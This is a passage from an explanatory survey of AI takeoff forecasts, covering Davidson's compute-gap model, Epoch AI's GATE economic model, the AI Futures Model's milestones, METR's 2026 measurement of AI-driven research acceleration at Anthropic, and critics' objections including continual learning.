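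Faster growth in effective compute shortens the takeoff as well as the wait for it. At 10.7-fold a year, it grows by four orders of magnitude in just under four years with no extra help from AI, half as long as in Davidson's simple estimate. Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold software progress would shorten the takeoff further. None of these corrections tests the size of the gap, so the model could be right about the date of AGI and still wrong about how much AI can do two years earlier.

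### Objections and replies

The model places all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, measured in effective compute. But people can also make a task easier for AI by collecting examples of it or building a realistic place to practise. If an accounting firm records a million audits for training, AI may learn auditing long before other tasks that looked equally hard. Davidson accepts that the model leaves out data and training environments, and says this could make takeoff either faster or slower. He suggests a broader version in which developers could cross the gap with better data as well as more compute. AI's uneven strengths are his main reason for choosing a wider gap than the brain comparisons suggest, but this only changes how far apart the tasks are on the same scale.

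In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the evidence for the size of the gap "hand-wavy", and Davidson largely agrees. Davidson ranks the gap second only to the training requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. He therefore varies it across a wide range and reports the spread of results. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but the spread is only as reliable as the judgement used to choose the range. Alexander also suspects that forecasters tend to adjust such models until the dates match current opinion. He worries less about this for the three-year takeoff, since there was no common view for it to match. When he tried the interactive version, he could easily change the date of AGI, but he found it harder to find settings in which progress didn't accelerate sharply near the end.

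Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, object to the assumption of continuity because they think someone may find a new kind of AI that makes the compute trends irrelevant. Davidson found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, but put about a 6% chance on a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. That possibility is the main reason he thought takeoffs of under a year were more likely than the simulations implied.

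Other omissions point towards a slower takeoff. The model assumes that AI starts work as soon as it is capable enough, and that the people AI replaces move to other tasks immediately. Davidson expected only short delays in AI research and chipmaking, which face fewer regulations and don't need to persuade wary customers. He still lengthened his overall estimate by about 30% to allow for these frictions.

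The history of game-playing AI is another reason to expect a slower takeoff. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, Go and draughts, so crossing the human range in most paid work within ten years would break with precedent. Davidson replies that investment in those games grew slowly and that AI wasn't speeding up the research. The relevant range is also narrower than beginner to champion, because employers pay professionals, and a weak professional is much closer to the world champion than a beginner is. He still lists the question as a very important topic for further work.

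## GATE: task automation inside a model of the whole economy

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates how much investment in AI would be worth making, whereas Davidson chose the rates at which AI spending rises in his model. GATE places Davidson's compute gap inside a standard model of economic growth, so money for AI has to come out of consumption or other investment. Its tasks include physical work, so full automation covers bricklaying as well as accounting.

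The model is a loop of three modules. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra work raises world output, which pays for more investment.

### Buying effective compute

Money for AI can go on more chips, on research into better chips, or on research into better algorithms. A better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful at once, while a better chip design only helps with later purchases. *GATE* puts this into one equation for the world's stock of effective compute, *E*:

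$$\dot E = g_S E - 0.3E + I\,H\,S$$

Here *S* is software efficiency and *g_S* is its growth rate, so the first term applies to the whole stock. About 30% of chips wear out each year. The last term is new chips, where *I* is spending at normal prices and *H* is the computation a dollar buys.

Prices don't stay normal when buyers are in a hurry, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. If the world adds *x* times its existing stock of chips within a year, the default settings multiply the cost by

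$$\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8x}$$

Adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. The model also limits research progress, so algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as they were in 2025 and chips at most 100,000 times, with progress slowing as they approach those limits.

### Which tasks AI can do, and how many copies do them

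The second module converts effective compute, *C*, into the share of tasks automated, which rises linearly with the logarithm of *C* across the compute gap until it reaches 100%. By default, full automation takes *T* = 10^36.5 effective FLOP and the gap is just under six orders of magnitude, so the share stays at 10% until *C* reaches about 10^30.6, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in *C*. The value of *T* is a rough estimate from Cotra's report. The gap is based on a guess that AI would begin to automate substantially more work within a decade, during which training runs would grow by five orders of magnitude. The paper describes the evidence for this as weak.

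*C* depends on both the size of the largest training run and the amount of computation used at runtime, because AI can manage harder tasks by computing for longer. In GATE, 100 times as much runtime computation has the same effect as ten times as much training computation, up to a limit of 100,000 times as much at runtime. A training run can therefore count as up to about 300 times its real size. Even so, the largest training run has to grow more than 200-fold from its starting size of 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the share of tasks rises above 10%.

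Epoch AI inferred that 10% from spending on computing, not from a count of tasks. This spending had grown from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. The researchers fixed the model's other settings and solved for the share of automated tasks that would produce this much spending. The share of tasks is far higher than the share of spending because computers do their tasks so cheaply. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo arrived at a similar figure when they estimated that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. If the model started with no tasks automated, the computers already running AI would have no economic value in it.

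Knowing which tasks AI can do (economists call this the extensive margin) doesn't settle how much of each task it does (the intensive margin). GATE measures the second in "digital workers", meaning the number of people it would take to do the same work. For a task *i*, where 0 is the easiest task and 1 the hardest, the number is

$$N_i=\frac{\text{runtime compute given to task } i}{R_i},\qquad R_i=10^{15+9i}\times\max\!\left(1,\frac{c_i}{C_T}\right)^{2}$$

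*R_i* is the computation needed to replace one person on task *i* for a year, *c_i* is the training compute that task requires, and *C_T* is the largest training run so far. The easiest task needs 10^15 FLOP a year, a figure taken from software that reads printed characters. The hardest needs 10^24, somewhat above an estimate of the human brain's computation. The model starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI. If all of it went to a single task, it would supply 10 trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

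The second factor in *R_i* raises the runtime compute for a task when the largest training run so far is smaller than the task calls for. If a task calls for a run ten times larger, each digital worker needs 100 times as much compute to run. This multiplier falls as training runs grow, so AI can do a task in principle for some time before the compute needed is low enough for it to do much of that task.

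### A planner who knows the future

In the third module, people and digital workers together produce the world's output. On an automated task GATE adds the two groups together, and on any other task it counts only people. It then combines all the tasks into one quantity of effective labour, *W*:

$$W=\left(\int_0^1 (\text{workers on task } i)^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad Y=A\,W^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

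*Y* is world output, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and *A* is the general level of technology, which stays constant. The negative value of *ρ*, −0.65 by default, makes tasks complements, so a shortage of work on one task limits the value of abundant work on the others. Because output also depends on capital, doubling effective labour while capital stays the same raises output by only 57%.

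A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year it divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. It aims to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over the long run. Consumption next year counts for about 5% less than consumption today, and an extra dollar counts for less as people get richer. A computer finds the best plan by starting with a guess and adjusting it repeatedly.

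By default, GATE's planner knows the whole automation curve in advance, so it spends heavily before AI has produced much. In Christiano's argument, by contrast, somewhat capable AI earns money, and this attracts investors. In GATE, tasks are automated gradually, but the prospect of a single endpoint, full automation, drives much of the early investment.

### How much growth at what share of tasks

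In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's developers, reported how fast the simulated world economy grows as automation spreads. They call growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, "explosive".

| Settings | Share of tasks automated | Growth in world output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | Above 20% |
| Default | About 50–70% | Above 30% |
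| Three added frictions | 40% | 12% |
| Three added frictions | About 100% | Above 30% |

The developers had expected explosive growth by the end of automation, but were surprised that it came so early. Since the simulation begins at 10%, reaching 30% takes only 1.3 of the nearly six orders of magnitude in the gap. If this is right, a forecaster who waits for an AI that can do everything will miss the start of the economic transformation by a wide margin. Even the 12% growth in the version with frictions is close to the peak rates of the East Asian economies in the 20th century.

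GATE's developers added three optional frictions because the default results looked too extreme. The first makes the planner value research spending at a tenth of its worth, because companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. The second gives the planner a 50% chance that automation will stop for good at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will reach 100%. The third prevents workers from changing tasks, so people whose work AI takes over can't help with the work that remains.

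The test of uncertainty is mild because the two possible curves are identical up to 30%, and the planner learns which one is true as soon as AI passes that point. By 40%, where the model shows 12% growth, the planner is no longer uncertain, and the only remaining effects come from lower investment in earlier years. The more optimistic curve is also always the true one. Users can impose a lower ceiling, and Epoch AI reports broadly similar behaviour up to that ceiling as long as it is high enough.

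An economy with 30% or 40% of its tasks automated could grow faster or slower than the table shows, because growth at any moment depends on how quickly AI is taking on new tasks and how quickly the number of digital workers is rising. An economy that took twenty years to go from 10% to 30% would be growing much more slowly when it reached 30% than one that took two years. The pace of automation and the growth in digital workers both depend on investment, so the figures in the table are only as believable as the investment behind them.

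In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) used the model's public website to shrink the compute gap. They reduced it from 55% to 40% of the distance between the largest training run at the start and full automation. The growth surge then came in 2028 instead of 2027, and full automation also came a little later. A smaller gap delays the start of automation because *T* stays the same. The delay in full automation fits the feedback that a pure threshold model leaves out: when AI does less work early on, there is less extra output to invest in reaching full automation.

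### Predictions the developers don't believe

With its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand. Benzell points out that an average that high would require fast growth nearly everywhere, including among people who mine ore by hand.

The investment figures are just as far from reality. The model's optimal spending on AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. The developers estimate that the major AI companies spent around $200 billion in 2024. The planner spends so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work might capture a large part of that, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum. If the planner undervalues research, the initial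 investment barely changes. If the planner is also uncertain, the investment falls to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the mismatch, including fear of regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism among investors, but they can't say which matters most. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that harm from AI would count against investing more.

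The mismatch is at least as good a reason to doubt the planner. Epoch AI's own range for *T* runs from 10^33 to 10^41, so a real investor doesn't know whether full automation is a few years or many decades away. The optional uncertainty covers only how far automation can go, so the planner still knows how much compute each step will take. That knowledge gives the planner far more reason to spend a quarter of world output at once than any real investor has.

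The model is also unrealistic near the end of automation and after it. Training is useful in GATE mainly because it increases the share of tasks AI can do, so the planner stops training AI once that share reaches 100%. Epoch AI notes that in reality there may be valuable tasks that no person can do, and training AI to do them would still be useful. GATE is therefore of little use for studying the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is what Bostrom meant by takeoff.

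GATE is also a poor tool for studying near-threshold cases, where the compute gap is very small. Automation then becomes "jumpy" and the computer may fail to find the best plan, so the developers advise keeping the gap between 40% and 80% of the distance to *T*. With the default *T*, that is 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude, whereas Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The simulation also moves forward a year at a time, so it can't show a takeoff that lasts only a few months. GATE's gradual results are not evidence against a sudden takeoff, because its recommended settings leave out most of the ways to get one.

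### Why a software-only takeoff doesn't fit

In a software-only takeoff, AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that it needs few additional chips and little economic growth. *AI 2027* relies on something close to this. GATE rules it out through its equation for software progress, in which *I_S* is the money spent on software research each year:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I_S^{\,0.14}$$

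The term *S*^−*φ* makes further progress harder as software improves, and *θ* is a constant that matches the equation to recent progress. The exponent on spending is small because, when research expands quickly, people duplicate each other's work and some of the extra money goes to higher wages for the same researchers. Even before research gets any harder, doubling the rate of progress takes about 140 times as much money, and increasing it tenfold takes about 14 million times as much. Starting from $5 billion a year, the tenfold increase would require more than 600 times the world's present output.

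GATE tracks how much money goes into software research but not who does it, so AI speeds up software progress by making the world richer. The model can't represent an AI company that runs a million copies of a good AI researcher without paying a million salaries. In Davidson's model, by contrast, AI does the research directly. Potlogea and Ho say that software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year in GATE only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. The developers chose spending as the input because it was simpler. The results don't include a software-only takeoff because of that choice, so its absence isn't evidence about how likely one is.

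### Criticism from both directions

People who expect rapid change find other parts of the model too cautious. The general level of technology never rises, so AI can't raise output by discovering better medicines or materials. The developers left out such progress partly because, in many versions of the equations, it would make growth so fast that consumption had no limit and the planner's problem would be hard to solve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, nevertheless thought it improved on earlier takeoff models in modelling how AI earns money by automating work and how that money pays for more chip factories.

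Sceptics object that the model lets software replace a plumber without anyone building a robot. *GATE*'s launch announcement concedes that AI would probably need additional equipment for such work. The model also leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology, the power of large AI companies to hold back supply, and any shortage of training data. The size of the training runs is another problem. At the default settings, full automation needs a run of about 10^34 effective FLOP, even with the most help from extra runtime. This would still be 10^30 physical FLOP if algorithms had already reached their 10,000-fold ceiling. The technical paper cites research showing that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP.

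Benzell and Fradkin focus on the automation curve, which they consider essentially made up. The most pessimistic settings the website allowed still gave 10% growth around 2030, and Benzell argues that a useful planning tool should include the possibility of no takeoff. He also doubts that one planner can represent rival laboratories that each train a similar model. He says that dividing the training figures among five leading laboratories might delay the results by only a year, but he would like users to be able to try it.

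Potlogea and Ho reply that each new bottleneck makes it harder to tell whether the modellers are forcing the result. They still think the model should make confident sceptics less confident. In their view, the chance that growth can exceed 30% a year by the end of the century is at least 1% and at most 99%. This conclusion is modest and doesn't depend on any particular date, so most of the model's failures don't undermine it.

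In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub is more favourable than the podcasters. He recommends the paper to other economists and praises its treatment of bottlenecks and its distinction between software, which improves every chip, and hardware, which improves only new ones. He mainly disagrees with the idea that AI turns labour into something the world can accumulate. He argues that a digital worker is a program that someone switches on and off, and that algorithms and specialised equipment are what accumulate. He also finds the trade-off between training and runtime unclear. Large models usually cost more to run per word, so the paper needs to explain why they would cost less per task.

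Golub would also like the model to include taxes and subsidies, because many readers will want to use it to judge policy. He doubts that the world necessarily spends too little on AI research. Companies don't receive all the benefits of their discoveries, but they also don't bear all the risks, such as a loss of control over weapons, so slower development might be better for society.

The criticism most relevant to the growth figures concerns *ρ*, the single number that describes how tasks depend on one another. Benzell objects that it must be the same for every pair of tasks, so that trimming hedges and driving buses combine in the same way as washing hair and cutting it. Golub worries that it never changes. An AI that handles routine work may make an experienced consultant more valuable for a few years, then become good enough to supervise or replace the consultant. New kinds of work may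 also appear while AI takes over the old ones, but GATE's list of tasks is fixed. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if *ρ* could change over time or differ across the economy.

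## Milestones marked on a continuous curve: the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced its chain of milestones with the AI Futures Model, in which AI gradually automates coding and research and the milestones are points along the way. The model covers much less of the economy than GATE, but it includes AI doing AI research, which GATE leaves out. It mainly forecasts how quickly a leading company can improve its software. It derives AI's general abilities from this only roughly, and leaves out the automation of chipmaking and of the wider economy.

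### What the older model assumed

The forecasters had already allowed for some help from AI before their first milestone, the superhuman coder. They assumed that AI halfway to this milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would give half the superhuman coder's uplift on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder gives an uplift of 5x and today's AI gives none, AI halfway there gives about 2.2x. This method interpolates smoothly between two guesses and doesn't model which tasks AI can do.

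Much like Davidson's model and GATE, the new model calculates the uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Those two models base their estimates of the compute needed for full automation on comparisons with the human brain, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolates from a benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters guess what time horizon full automation of coding requires and estimate how much effective compute it will take to reach it.

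### From coding tasks to faster research

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. In general form:

$$f(C)=\min\left(1,\;\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(\log_{10}C-m)}}\right)$$

Here *C* is effective compute, *m* sets where the curve is steepest, *k* sets how steep it is, and *a* is its ceiling. An ordinary logistic curve has a ceiling of 1 and never reaches it, which would mean that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. The forecasters find that unrealistic, so they set the ceiling above 1, which lets the curve reach 100% at a finite amount of compute.

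The model combines the work of human coders and AI into one quantity of coding labour. More coding labour lets a company run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power. If its coders suddenly work 100 times as fast, the company still has the same chips to test their ideas on, so further gains in coding speed add less and less.

The company can still choose its experiments better. The forecasters call this skill "research taste", which includes setting research directions and learning from results. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses in his August 2026 settings that the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste also improves with effective compute, and better taste produces better software, which raises effective compute further.

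The model marks three main milestones on the way up:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace a company's whole coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has taste to match the top human researcher. A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

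The formulas are the same before and after each milestone. But once AI can do all the research, the length of the takeoff depends largely on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, and each doubling of research uplift would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the *AI 2027* ratio and about 45 months at the newer model's median ratio.

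The forecasters are very unsure of this ratio. Doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. More chips and better coding also shorten the takeoff in practice. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within three years. He raised that to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

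### All at once, or with a long tail

One parameter sets how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty. If they differ very little, nearly all of them become automatable at about the same level of compute, and the model behaves much like a threshold model. If they differ greatly, AI does most coding early but needs far more compute to do the last few tasks.

The ceiling in the equation can greatly change how long the last tasks take to automate. Suppose that on two curves, AI needs one order of magnitude more effective compute to go from 50% to 90% of coding tasks. With a ceiling of 1.1, the last 10% takes about another half an order of magnitude, or three months if effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. With a ceiling of 1.01, it takes 1.2 orders of magnitude, or eight months. The curves are hard to tell apart before 90%, since they go from 50% to 70% in 0.44 and 0.39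 orders of magnitude. Data from the middle of the curve are therefore a poor guide to how long the last 10% will take.

AC depends on the last few tasks, because a company can't do without its coders while AI still fails at them. Most of the increase in research speed could therefore come well before AC or close to it, depending on the shape of the curve.

### Three to five years later

With Lifland's median settings, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The difference is a little over three years if the older model assumes steady exponential growth in time horizons. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

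| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from AI improving more slowly on METR's tasks than the forecasters had expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model.

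The largest change corrects two mistakes about AI that falls short of the milestone. In the older model, a constant 2x uplift permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, an assumption the forecasters hadn't realised they were making. In practice, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in growth fades unless research effort keeps rising. The forecasters had also expected too much uplift from intermediate AI, and a bug accounted for about half of that error. So even a forecast built around a milestone can move by years when the forecasters change their minds about partial automation.

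The medians then moved earlier again over the next eight months.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was due more to new evidence. The AI Futures Project had assumed that time horizons double every 5.5 months, and newer models led Daniel Kokotajlo to shorten this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one.

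### Forecasting from the help AI already gives

That kind of revision is a weakness of the time-horizon method. Kokotajlo had wondered in December whether a one-month horizon would be enough for AC or AC would need a 100-year horizon. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years of progress at four months per doubling.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means AI provides no speedup.

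Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling of uplift minus one every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$t=5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 5\times 4.25\approx 21\text{ months}$$

This puts AC in May 2028. The date depends little on where the milestone is set. Using 32x, the full model's median for uplift at AC, adds less than four months. Present-day uplift has a much larger effect. Starting at 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, would delay AC until 2030.

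Evidence about present-day uplift is inconsistent. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put it at about 4x on average. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a judgement between these sources.

Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is also a compromise. In the surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the company's newest model at the time was above its long-run trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC would arrive in late 2027.

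The full model can use coding uplift, time horizons or AI company revenue to estimate when AC will arrive. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three, which made him somewhat more confident. But the estimates are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs for each. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may still have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

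### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Less than three months after the August forecast, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up research much more than the model allowed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

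METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

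The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across alternative analyses, and only 1.4x when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case some of the acceleration is an illusion, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, so real-world ability may not have improved as quickly.

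A sudden jump may explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone fits less well, but combining the two leaves less lasting acceleration to attribute to AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but one published figure supports the headline estimate. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version of the same report, although Anthropic thought its own estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,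 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling a company's overall rate of progress is much harder than doubling its researchers' productivity. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

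AI researchers mainly speed up the software side of effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, with 1.0 coming from software and 0.7 from computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total to 3.4 requires software to add 2.7, so software progress has to be 2.7 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times.

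Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes still more, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Cotra's rough guess is a labour uplift of 10x. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the two figures only weakly support each other, because her estimate depends on several rough assumptions and the staff may be overestimating the help they get, as Kokotajlo suspected in August.

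By Kokotajlo's numbers, AC needs a coding uplift of about 20x, so a 10x uplift across all research labour would put Anthropic quite close to it. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. If both findings are right, AI has greatly accelerated research before reaching any of the AI Futures Model's milestones, which a pure threshold model would not predict.

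### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 1 plus 80% of METR's extra 0.9. Even in Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive in August, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The estimated speed-up is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

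The acceleration was much less surprising if its true value was closer to the low end of METR's range. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3x, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.3 to AI gives an AI speed-up of 1.24x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, a range that includes this figure.

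The forecasters used several methods to date SAR from the new evidence.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
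| Keep only the AI Futures simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The earliest date in the table comes from the full model. The forecasters kept only the simulations that match METR's figure, so they rely on futures that were very unlikely under their model, along with whatever else is unusual about those futures. For example, in the median case AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is plausible, since in unpublished early tests Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. SAR came later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because in many simulations that matched only the November figure, the speed-up had been growing even faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months.

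Every forecaster in the group expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's forecast for SAR had moved earlier since August, when he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecasters considered both wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion. They infer that recent points on the capabilities index must each have added a larger factor of uplift than earlier points did. The December 2025 model had reduced the speed-up from AI that falls short of full automation, which was the largest reason for its later dates. The November evidence suggests that this reduction was too large. Diminishing returns still apply, though, and are one reason Cotra thinks the uplift to labour must be so large.

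### Dating SAR from Anthropic's own research tasks

Anthropic has published a graph showing the percentage of its research and development tasks at each of several levels of automation over time. Lifland and his co-authors extended these trends to get their estimate of late 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

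This is the closest thing yet to a task-fraction curve measured inside an AI company. It is more direct than a benchmark because the tasks are the company's own work. But SAR, like AC, depends on the last few tasks, so the extrapolation assumes they won't take long to automate, which data from the middle of the curve can't confirm. It also assumes that automation won't speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. If it does speed up, the estimate will be too late.

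### Where critics part with the new dates

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates, but thinks much of the evidence was visible months before. He also thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

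The economist's distinction between labour and equipment also matters for the 1.7x figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run more experiments without making its training runs grow faster. Any progress from those extra experiments is not due to AI labour.

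Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model assumes that general expertise follows from better AI research, so faster research brings both milestones closer. But many people with later forecasts think that AI will need data from other fields, and that automating AI research won't supply it quickly. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

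*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model that separates research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which AI can practise because the large run gives a clear answer. The other is judging whether better test scores will make the AI more useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation per year of such progress, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

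## The view that one missing ability holds automation back

If weakness in one research skill could delay expert-level AI by 20 months, a weakness that affects more tasks could delay the automation of office work in general. A gating ability is one that AI must have to do many tasks it could otherwise do. Once AI has it, those tasks become automatable at about the same time, even if AI's other skills improved gradually.

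The ability most often named as missing is continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience on the job after training has ended. People with very different forecasts take this view seriously, including Kokotajlo, who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 but counts the lack of continual learning among the more plausible limits on progress.

### Why a capable assistant may not be an employee

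In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) based the argument on his own work. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, self-contained language tasks. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person, because a person would learn what he liked.

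Patel grants that AI can do many of the subtasks in an office job reasonably well. But he thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. A model begins each session with the abilities it had when training ended, and users can improve its work only by giving it better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing the next one written notes. He concludes that firms can give AI pieces of a job but can't employ it. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

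Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could collect training data on each of them. The disagreement is partly about whether a job is a fixed list of tasks. Developers can work through such a list, but they will never finish if much of the job depends on the particular firm and changes from week to week.

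Continual learning would remove the same obstacle to automation in many jobs, so Patel expects a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" when someone solves it. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

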